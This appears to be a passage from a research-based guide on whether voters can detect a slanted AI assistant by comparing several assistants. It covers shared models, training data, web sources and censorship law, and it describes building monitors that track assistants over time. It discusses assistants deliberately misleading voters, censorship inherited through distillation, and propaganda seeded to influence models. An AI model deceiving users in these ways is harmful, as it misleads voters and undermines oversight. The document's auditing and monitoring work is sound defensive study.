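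The four-in-ten figure may not hold for the general population, because Pyo and colleagues chose people who already used several assistants in complementary ways. It also counts anyone who ever cross-checks, while catching a slant depends on how often people check any given answer. The checking that participants described was mostly for work, where an error would have consequences for them. Four participants sometimes stayed with a familiar assistant because another would lack information about their background. A wildlife photographer said that Gemini knew he was "crazy about birds" and that teaching Claude the same would be too annoying. Such familiarity matters less for a question about Holt's vote, which needs no personal background, but it helps keep people asking the same assistant first.

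People mostly verify AI answers using sources other than AI. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American AI users and found that most verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting the sources. In an experiment, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) gave participants a chatbot and web search, then asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Of 199 people, 33 said they always checked its answers, 115 checked under certain conditions and 51 did not mention checking. Many said they preferred the search results when the two disagreed.

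Most people check answers only under certain conditions, so a slant has to avoid those conditions to succeed. Warren and colleagues found that people were sceptical of medical answers regardless of how they were labelled. A candidate's voting record probably feels less risky than a drug's side effects, because a voter who gets it wrong suffers no harm that she would notice. Signs of confidence can also discourage checking. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A provider that wanted to mislead voters about Holt would be unlikely to label the claim as doubtful.

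Better tools could lead more people to compare answers. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Boston University that gives students free access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google through one website. Other products send one question to several models and show the answers side by side, so users don't have to ask each model separately, though they still have to decide what to make of a disagreement.

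### What people do when the answers conflict

Experiments disagree about whether people respond to a conflict at all. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), participants' answers matched an AI's 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when it was inconsistent. This drop is large, but participants still agreed with the AI most of the time when it contradicted itself.

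Two other experiments found no such effect. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) reports that showing people several responses from a model instead of one did not significantly change how trustworthy or reliable they thought it was. Some participants checked the responses against each other, but one took disagreement between them as a sign that the system knew more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI's advice combined separate assessments based on different kinds of data, and some participants could see those assessments. People followed the advice more when the assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement made no difference, even though it was a useful sign that the AI might be wrong. The interface never explained what a disagreement meant, which may be why people ignored it.

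All three concern disagreement within one system. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) comes closer to the case of several assistants. In the main part of the study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions about strangers: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. After a first guess, each person saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

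People were more accurate with three AI advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. In the income task, for example, average accuracy rose from about 71% to 74%. Five advisers brought no further gain. The table shows the most informative result, which is how often people with three advisers kept a correct first guess when most of the AIs were wrong.

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
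|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

In every task, a single dissenting AI made people much more likely to stick with the correct answer. This is good evidence that one independent provider is valuable. If three assistants all say that Holt voted for the closure, even a voter who correctly remembers otherwise may go along with them, but one honest assistant could be enough to prevent that.

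Dissent helps a lone liar in the same way. On the income task, people who had guessed wrong corrected themselves 90% of the time when all three AIs were right, but only 46% of the time when one of the three agreed with their mistake. A slanted assistant that is outvoted can still stop many of its users from accepting what the others say. When five advisers split three to two, people were no more accurate after the advice than before.

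The participants were making unfamiliar predictions, and nobody could look up the answers. A voter with a factual question can check the council's minutes. But the participants also had no political stake in who would get a second date, as voters do in an election. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes studies in which people could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking bot. Among liberals, 88.8% picked the left-leaning bot, and among conservatives, 64.2% picked the right-leaning one. A voter whose two assistants disagree about Holt may likewise believe the one closer to their own politics.

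Experience is also unlikely to teach her which assistant to believe, because she seldom finds out who was right about politics. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, without such feedback, people's reliance on an assistant did not track how often it erred. In one of its experiments, people could tell that some assistants made more mistakes than others, but this did not change how much they relied on them. The paper also warns that people may mistake evidence that an AI has its own aims for innocent error. Someone who catches Assistant A in a lie about Holt could well dismiss it as a glitch.

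Asking an AI to help check answers also carries a risk. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI answers were correct. Those given supporting information written by a language model were about as accurate overall as those who had only the source document, but they did much worse on the wrong answers, which are the ones someone trying to detect deception needs to catch.

### An assistant's share of attention

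The number of people who use an assistant is a poor measure of its power to mislead them, since some of them have other sources. The economist Andrea Prat addressed this problem for news media in *Media Power* (2018). Prat's index is based on an outlet's attention share, which is the average fraction of people's attention it receives across the population. A person who follows n sources equally contributes 1/n to the average for each of those sources and zero for any other. An outlet with a larger attention share could move an election further by slanting its reporting. The index assumes the worst case, a credulous audience, so it sets an upper limit on an outlet's power and does not predict what the outlet will do.

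If 60 out of 100 people use Assistant A, its attention share depends on how much they use other sources. If 50 of them use only A and ten divide their attention equally between A and one other source, A's share is (50 + 10 × ½)/100, or 55%. If all 60 divide their attention equally among A and two other sources, its share is only 20%. A reaches 60 people in both cases, but it has much more power over them in the first.

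Most use of AI assistants is concentrated in a few apps. In April 2026, ChatGPT had 38.1% of daily users of chatbot apps in the United States, Gemini about 25% and Claude 13.1%, according to the May edition of Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of the year, according to an estimate by Sensor Tower, another app-tracking firm, cited by PYMNTS.

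But the index is supposed to cover every source of news, and assistants look weak by that measure. If, for illustration, the 10% of people who use chatbots for news each week got a fifth of their news that way, all assistants together would account for 2% of the public's attention to news. An assistant with 38% of that would account for less than 1%, far less than a large television network would.

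This result is reassuring about the headlines, but we can learn little from it about more obscure questions. If a voter asks Assistant A how Holt voted and looks nowhere else, A has all of her attention on that question, however many newspapers she reads. Those newspapers still count in the index even if none of them mentions the vote. To judge an assistant's power to mislead, we would need its attention share for each question, and that share will be highest on the questions that other sources neglect.

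The index also has to combine everything one company controls. Google runs a search engine, the AI summaries above its results and Gemini, so someone who consults all three has one source by this measure. The assumption of a credulous audience may also be less extreme for assistants than it seems, since the Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

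### How many comparisons that leaves

Suppose ten million people receive the same slanted answer. Apptopia's figure implies that 14% of them use more than one assistant. If 5% of that group put the same question to their second assistant, then 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.007, so 0.7% of the ten million, or 70,000 people, compare the answers. The 5% is an assumption for this example, and no survey described here measures it.

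That may well be enough people to raise an alarm. Even if only one in ten of them recognises the slant and says so publicly, that is 7,000 people. But the other 9.93 million haven't compared answers, and they may never hear of the complaints.

The low rate of comparison limits protection far more than the number of assistants people use. If 82% of users had more than one assistant, as Awan and colleagues found among enthusiasts, and the same 5% of them compared answers, only 4.1% of all users would compare. Even if everyone had two assistants, more than half would have to check the same answer for comparison to directly protect a majority.

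Checking sources outside AI probably matters more. If 5% of the 86% who use one assistant looked the claim up in a search engine or a newspaper, another 430,000 people would have checked it, six times as many as compared two assistants. People who use one assistant can also benefit from competition without checking anything, if they chose their assistant based on a good evaluation.

An alarm is less likely when the audience is small. If 0.7% of users compare answers and one in ten of those speaks up, each person who receives the answer has a 0.07% chance of raising the alarm. About 4,300 people must receive it for a 95% chance that at least one speaks up. If Assistant A told only 500 voters in one town the lie about Holt, the chance would be about 30%.

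The people who compare answers are also unlikely to be a random sample. Holt's supporters have the most reason to doubt a claim that makes Holt look bad, and people who follow politics closely are the most likely to know where to check it. This makes an alarm more likely, since these people are motivated and may know a journalist. Undecided voters who take little interest in politics benefit less, though theirs may be the votes the lie could change.

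All of these figures assume that the second source gives a different answer, which it will not do if it shares the slant.

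## Check whether the providers are independent

If five assistants give a voter the same account of Holt's record, she has five confirmations only if they reached it separately. If they all took it from one website, she has checked only that source. Competition gives no provider a reason to correct a slant that every provider shares, so anyone relying on comparison needs to know what the assistants have in common. They may share a model, training data, web sources or a government, and researchers have documented cases of each.

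### One model behind several products

A company can offer an assistant without training its own model. It can rent one, or download one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, notes in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) that one model may run its developer's own chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and an independent writing app. A restriction built into the model can carry over to all of them.

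DeepSeek publishes its weights, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that products built on them can inherit its political restrictions without their users knowing. The restrictions can also spread through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into six smaller ones, four based on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. According to research cited in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it. In one example from *R1dacted* (2025), which tested all six with 10,030 sensitive prompts, a distilled model avoids a question by introducing itself as DeepSeek-R1 and recommending the official documentation. Someone who compares DeepSeek with a product running on one of the Llama versions may think she is comparing a Chinese model with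 an American one.

Two products with the same model can still give different answers because each provider adds its own filters and other software (Metaxa and Engler, 2026, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*). A filter affects only the service that runs it, whereas a restriction trained into the weights stays in the model whichever company runs it (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*). Comparing one company's service with another company's copy of the same model is therefore a useful way to check the first company's filters, but it can't check the model itself.

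Sometimes the only sign of a connection is in the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. One model from Google and one from Writer, which sells AI to businesses, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Separately developed models would be very unlikely to match so closely by chance.

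### The same training data

Companies that train their own models still draw on much of the same text. Many use Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab searched it for articles from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites. The lab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later.

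A page in the archive does not necessarily end up in a model. When DFRLab gave a Llama model the opening sentence of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But it could not reproduce articles from a different Russian operation, even though the archive had nearly 10,000 of its pages. Developers can also remove such material. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered out the Pravda sites along with other domains under EU sanctions. A common archive produces a shared slant only if several providers leave the same material in.

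Several providers apparently trained their models on Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, that matched text scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up only 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese documents, but up to 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

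Waight and colleagues then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models supplied the second half 3% to 10% of the time. The models came from at least two competitors, since Fortune (2026) lists versions of Claude and GPT. To test the effect of such text, the researchers trained Llama 2 on more of it. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

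Commercial models show the pattern we would expect if they had learned from the same material. Human raters compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the tests on newer models and found that every one still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese. Someone who compares two American assistants in Chinese may therefore find the same bias in both, even if neither company intended it. They might learn more by asking one of the assistants again in English.

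### The same websites

Assistants that search the web can share a slant even if their training had nothing in common. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven assistants on American election questions in September 2026. Its prompts involved twelve partisan sites made to look like local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

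All seven assistants did this, though at very different rates:

| Assistant | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

Readers can't tell from a name like *The Alaska Independent* who is behind the site. A local news outlet, the *Juneau Independent*, reported that the site belonged to American Independent Media, and that *The Alaska Navigator* belonged to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. The fake local news site in the Holt example would hide its owner in the same way.

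Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard attributes at least part of the gap to the progressive networks publishing more at the time. If so, whoever publishes most can tilt several competing assistants in the same direction without any provider's help. The two figures also add up to exactly 48.2%, which implies no answer cited sites from both sides.

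The audit is a limited measure of independence. NewsGuard wrote its prompts around these sites, so assistants may cite them less often when answering ordinary election questions. An assistant can also cite a partisan site for a true claim. The published rates do not show how often several assistants cited the same site in answer to the same question, which a voter comparing them would need to know. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources.

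An earlier NewsGuard audit started a dispute about how false claims get into several assistants at once. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was writing for AI systems instead of human readers, a tactic now called LLM grooming.

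Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted answers that mentioned a claim in order to debunk it. In their own test, they repeatedly put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, collecting 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with some warning or as one side of a disagreement.

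All 34 answers citing Pravda came from narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, which are subjects with so few good sources that a search returns whatever is left. Lawfare argues that voids and deliberate seeding both contribute. The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can pick a subject that nobody else has written about.

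Both sides agree that assistants are most exposed to bad sources on obscure questions, such as an old vote by a county councillor, and that matters more for judging independence than their dispute does. But nearly all the citations in the data-void study came from Copilot, so a user who checked its answer against one of the other three assistants would usually not have seen the same source again.

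Switching from AI to an ordinary search may not help. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results did. Wikipedia can have the same problem, as DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes Pravda sites among its sources.

### The same law or the same pressure

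*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, describes the test China uses to enforce its rules on AI content. A provider must submit 2,000 test questions, and its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of them, either by refusing or by staying within approved limits. The model may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions. The provider must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered under these rules, all with the same examiner on the subjects the test covers.

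In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time and the others at most 2.8%. The Chinese models were also more likely to give completely wrong answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

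The gap was much smaller on less sensitive questions, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were simply worse. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate and was the only one of the four that predated the 2023 rules. But Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove that regulation caused the difference.

Somebody in London can ask DeepSeek and ChatGPT the same question about Tiananmen and see the difference within a minute. This is much harder in Beijing, because China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. A user there can compare DeepSeek with Baidu's Ernie Bot, but if both refuse, she learns only that they follow the same rules. Comparison across borders has given clear warning about Chinese models, but it does little to protect the people who depend on them most.

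Models subject to the same law can still differ on some topics. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, and counted the answers in which material about China replaced material about the country in question. When the subject was a country's policy towards Taiwan, this happened in 86% of answers from Qwen, 81% from DeepSeek, 75% from Kimi and 42% from GLM. When the subject was a country's political opposition, it happened in 69% of answers from Kimi and 19% from DeepSeek. Someone using only Chinese assistants could therefore catch Kimi changing the subject from Estonia's opposition by comparing its answer with DeepSeek's, but would be much less likely to catch it on questions about policy towards Taiwan.

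Those figures are for questions in English. On the ten most affected topics, the average rate rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin, and GLM, the most reliable of the four in English, went from 8% to 62%. An assessor who tested only in English would conclude that GLM was a good check on the others, but it would be a poor one for people asking in Mandarin, who would most need it. CEIAS ran each question once and had Claude score the answers, so small differences between models mean little, but the differences between languages are large.

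Government pressure can also take milder forms than a censorship law. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes a policy statement that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026. It concerns AI companies that secretly train their models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in response to factual questions. Calvert considers the premise speculative. Such a rule might deter a provider from lying about Holt. It could also push every American provider towards whatever the agency regards as undistorted, and comparing those providers would not reveal the shift.

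### How models treat leaders who punish criticism

Models can reflect a government's restrictions without being subject to its laws. In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models from six providers, sending its requests from Australia. It asked for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in five countries that actively punish criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second.

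The average conceals large differences, as these refusal rates for eight of the models show.

| Model | Provider | Places that permit criticism | Countries that punish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
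| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |

Models from Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Anthropic all lean the same way, so a user who consulted all four could find each more protective of the Thai king than of the British one. But a user who included Grok would have received her flyer. Google's two models differ from each other more than Gemini 3 Pro differs from DeepSeek-R1, so the brand is an unreliable guide to which answers are independent.

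The models' own explanations did not clarify their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, at least once giving the reason that it would not make one about any political leader, but it wrote all five about Donald Trump. The Board could not determine the cause, and lists training data, alignment methods and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. It also tested the underlying models without the filters and instructions of a consumer product, so the ChatGPT and Gemini apps may respond differently.

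The pattern also did not extend to all political requests. When the Board asked for an opinion about a leader or government, rather than a flyer or poem, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of countries. A shared slant may therefore appear in one kind of request but not in another on the same subject.

### How often models make the same mistake

Models also share ordinary errors more often than chance would predict. On the 71-model test, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so picking among them at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. On a second test, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

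Using models from different companies reduced this agreement only a little. After allowing for other factors, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on errors only about two percentage points more often on the first test, and seven on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first test, where more accurate pairs of models made more similar mistakes. The leading assistants, which people are most likely to compare, may therefore be among the least independent.

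Some of this agreement may come from the tests. If an answer key contains an error, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. A question can also include a wrong answer so tempting that people would choose it too. But even when an error is easy to make, comparing assistants that all make it won't reveal it.

Taking the majority answer from many models is a poor remedy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer. A monitor looking for warning signs should therefore investigate lone dissenters, because publishing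 only the consensus would discard its best evidence.

Models may vary more on politics than on exam questions. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) found that models refused similar requests about illegal activities but differed strongly on political subjects. A company's home country does not fully determine its model's politics. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, DeepSeek favoured China but also gave some Western leaders high ratings.

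### The effective number of checks

A standard formula in statistics converts a number of related sources into an equivalent number of independent ones. Survey researchers use it when they interview several people from the same neighbourhood, whose answers tend to be alike. For n assistants, it is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two assistants. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors are always equal.

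The formula comes from calculating how much random error remains after averaging. Suppose each assistant rates how strongly Holt supported the hospital, and each rating has an error with variance σ². The average of n ratings has a variance of (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). The average of m unrelated ratings would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

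With five assistants and a correlation of 0.6, the equivalent number of independent assistants is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Doubling the number of assistants to ten raises this only to 1.6, and no number of similar assistants can raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 1.7. Adding to the original five a sixth assistant whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it to 2. A monitor on a limited budget should therefore look for a different kind of source before adding more similar assistants.

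The formula measures only how well averaging the assistants' ratings reduces random error, so it does not detect a bias they all share. If all five assistants rate Holt ten points too low and their remaining errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the formula counts them as five independent checks, but their average is still ten points too low.

The correlation between pairs of assistants also doesn't determine the chance that at least one will disagree, which matters more for raising an alarm. Suppose each of five assistants gives a false answer to one question in ten. If their errors are independent and Assistant A misleads a voter, the chance that all four others will too is one in 10,000. If all five instead rely on the same website for 60% of questions and work independently on the rest, the correlation between any two is 0.6, and the chance that all four others repeat A's falsehood rises to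 about 60%. With a different pattern of shared sources, that chance would be different even if the correlation were the same.

An assessor also can't use Kim and colleagues' 60% as ρ in the formula, because it measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It doesn't reflect how often both were wrong on the same question, and guessing alone would have produced more than half of the 60%.

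### How to test for independence

An assessor can start by finding out which model and search service each assistant uses, who owns its provider and which governments regulate that provider. Two products that run on the same model should count as one when the concern is deception by the model, but as two when it is deception through their filters. Providers may not disclose all of this, so the assessor has to infer the rest from the assistants' answers.

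Errors reveal more about independence than overall agreement does, because two accurate assistants will agree on most questions even if they are independent. The assessor needs questions with known answers on the relevant subject. Suppose she asks Assistants A and B 200 questions about county politics, and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, she would expect both to be wrong on about two questions. If both are wrong on 13, the correlation between their errors is (13/200 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.6. She should then check whether they gave the same wrong answers and cited the same pages.

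She should do this separately for each subject and language. GLM's results in English and Mandarin show how misleading one overall figure could be. Some questions should cover topics that only one or two obscure sites have written about, as the narrow prompts by Alyukov and colleagues did, because a shared web source has the most influence there.

The checks above would miss a slant that every assistant shares and that the assessor's known answers don't cover. She can look for one by changing one detail of a request and comparing each assistant's new response with its original one. Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same political requests and changed only the country. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. They also responded cautiously to requests to organise people, even peacefully and in support of the government,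 which suggests that the restriction targets collective action more than criticism.

The assessor would ask each assistant for Holt's record on the hospital, then for the opponent's record on a comparable issue. If all five assistants report the opponent's votes and leave out Holt's, their agreement no longer looks reassuring. She would also need to ask neutral questions to rule out general caution as the explanation. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) made this kind of comparison with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of requests involving these claims and 70% of those involving benign ones, so its refusals reflected general caution about politics rather than protection of China.

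These tests measure whether assistants have made the same mistakes in the past, but they can't show whether the providers would give in to the same pressure in future. Two companies whose assistants make different mistakes may both depend on one government for contracts and permits, and their answers on a sensitive subject could converge as soon as that government asked. An assessor should therefore include at least one source outside that government's reach, as well as any original record, such as the council's minutes.

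## Build a monitor that compares assistants over time

A provider can change its assistant at any time, so a monitor has to repeat its questions and save the answers. Researchers have built several such monitors, mostly around elections, and others can learn from their choices and mistakes.

Three projects supply most of the evidence. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models election questions almost every day from July to November 2024. AI Watchman, described in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), tracks which texts on social issues models refuse to handle. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) requested 148,302 texts from six models in the weeks before Sweden's September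 2026 election. They made each request once, so their study compares providers but not dates.

### Choose the questions

Cen and colleagues call a question endogenous if its answer should stay the same over time, and exogenous if events should change the answer. How Holt voted on the hospital is endogenous, because the vote happened years ago, while who leads in the polls is exogenous. If an assistant changes its answer about the vote, the provider has probably changed the assistant, whereas a new answer about the polls may only reflect the news.

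This inference is weaker for assistants that search the web, since a new article about an old vote can change the answer too. Cen and colleagues ran some models without internet access and gave others search tools. A monitor that tests each assistant both ways can show whether a change appears only when the assistant searches.

They wrote 573 questions by hand, on subjects such as the candidates' backgrounds, voting procedures and election integrity, and added 32 from existing tests as a baseline. Using a fixed list made answers from different dates comparable, but it meant they couldn't follow up a strange answer or add a question when news broke. A monitor can avoid this problem by keeping a fixed core and adding a few topical questions each week, as long as it analyses the two sets separately.

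Whoever writes the list of topics decides which slants the monitor can find, so it helps to borrow an existing list. AI Watchman took 401 of its 421 topics from the subjects that Pew Research Center studies, and the other 20 from research on Chinese censorship. Bruinsma and colleagues took 97 of their 107 policy proposals from three popular Swedish voting guides. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) instead used Claude Opus 5 to help choose the presidential actions that five chatbot configurations then judged. Two of those configurations were also Claude Opus 5. Vasilyev acknowledges that the selection may reflect that model's view of what matters.

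During the 2026 US midterms, the LLM Election Observatory collected assistants' answers to election questions, along with the sources they cited. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) reproduces five of its questions. One is how voters can stay informed, and its answer should be fairly stable. The answers to two others should change with events: a request for recent stories about Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate, and a question about which party will win the Senate. The remaining two concern election fraud and what the result would mean for the Supreme Court, the economy and world conflicts.

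Hagar wanted three left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning articles for each question, and looked for them among those the assistants had cited on two days in September. For three of the five questions, the archive held too few right-leaning articles, and Hagar had to find five elsewhere. Right-leaning outlets may have published less on those questions, so the shortage doesn't prove a slant. But nobody could have noticed the shortage if the Observatory had kept the scores but not the citations.

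No list covers everything. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* tracked races from the US Senate down to one seat in Alaska's state senate, but a monitor using a list that broad would still miss the lie about Holt if the list left out the hospital.

### Fix the wording

People phrase the same question in many ways, and the phrasing affects how assistants answer. Cen and colleagues therefore combined their 573 questions with 22 variations, which added instructions such as "explain your reasoning" or details about the user, producing 12,606 questions. Bruinsma and colleagues combined 107 proposals with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to social media captions, and with neutral, favourable and unfavourable framings, producing 24,717 prompts for each model.

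A prompt meant to be neutral can still be slanted. In Bruinsma and colleagues' example, the neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which already invites support. No model opposed any proposal in most of its answers to neutral prompts. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that this may reflect the wording and choice of proposals as well as the models. A monitor can check for this by also asking about the opposite proposal, that Sweden should keep the krona, since an assistant that supports both is following the prompt.

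The order of questions can also affect the answers. Vasilyev gave each chatbot a list of presidential actions to score from −5 to +5, twice in a row every day, and shuffled the list overnight. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than two answers from the same day, most likely because of the shuffling. A monitor designed to detect small changes could register this small difference as a change in the assistant. Asking each question in a new conversation avoids the problem.

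### Choose products and a schedule

Most researchers reach models through an API, a connection that lets a program send thousands of questions. Bruinsma and colleagues used a service that passes requests on to all six models. But an API can leave out the filters, hidden instructions and search tools in the apps voters use. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covered seven consumer products, including the AI summaries in Google's search results, and found substantial differences in accuracy between them. It also found large gaps between answers in English and Spanish, so a monitor needs to test every language that voters use.

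Using both the API and the apps is best. The API gives enough answers for statistics, and asking the apps a smaller set of questions shows whether those answers resemble what the public sees. Access is not guaranteed, though. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that barriers to data access greatly restricted its study of chatbots other than Microsoft's Copilot. Metaxa and Engler expect some AI companies to threaten researchers with lawsuits, as social media companies have done, and want legislators to protect this kind of testing.

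The shorter the episodes a monitor must catch, the more often it must query the assistants. On five days between 15 and 21 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave Vasilyev markedly more neutral judgments than usual, then returned to normal. A weekly monitor that ran only on Thursdays or Sundays would have missed this. A provider that wanted to swing an election would need only the last few days before the vote, so a monitor should query assistants at least daily then.

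One answer per question is rarely enough, because an assistant can answer identical prompts differently. Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25 repetitions, which makes monitoring expensive. One round of the 2024 election study takes 12,606 × 12, or 151,272 answers. Fortune (2025) put the total at 16 million answers, or about 106 such rounds. At an assumed price of one cent per answer, that would cost $160,000, or $2.4 million with 15 repetitions of every question.

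Most monitoring projects have less money than that, but they also need fewer than 12,606 questions. Asking five assistants 100 questions each, 20 times a day, produces 10,000 answers, which would cost $100 a day at the same price per answer.

### Save the raw answers

A monitor should store the full text of each answer with its citations, the exact prompt, the time, the language and the settings. It should also record both the model name it requested and the name the provider reports back, as Hagar and Bruinsma et al. did. Providers can point some names at a new model at any time. One of the six models in the Swedish study, for example, was called "GPT Chat Latest".

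Recording technical details, such as why a response stopped, can prevent mistakes. Bruinsma and colleagues received 1,952 blank answers, 1,720 of them from DeepSeek. In the logs, the reason for stopping was the length limit for all but one of DeepSeek's blanks. Without that record, someone might have taken the blanks for censorship. DeepSeek's refusal rate was 2.9%, and counting the blanks as refusals would have raised it to about 9.7%. The researchers discovered the blanks only in a later audit because their software had recorded each one as a success.

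Although a monitor's operators can't ask last October's assistant a new question, saved text also lets them rescore its old answers if they later find a fault in their scoring method.

### Score the answers

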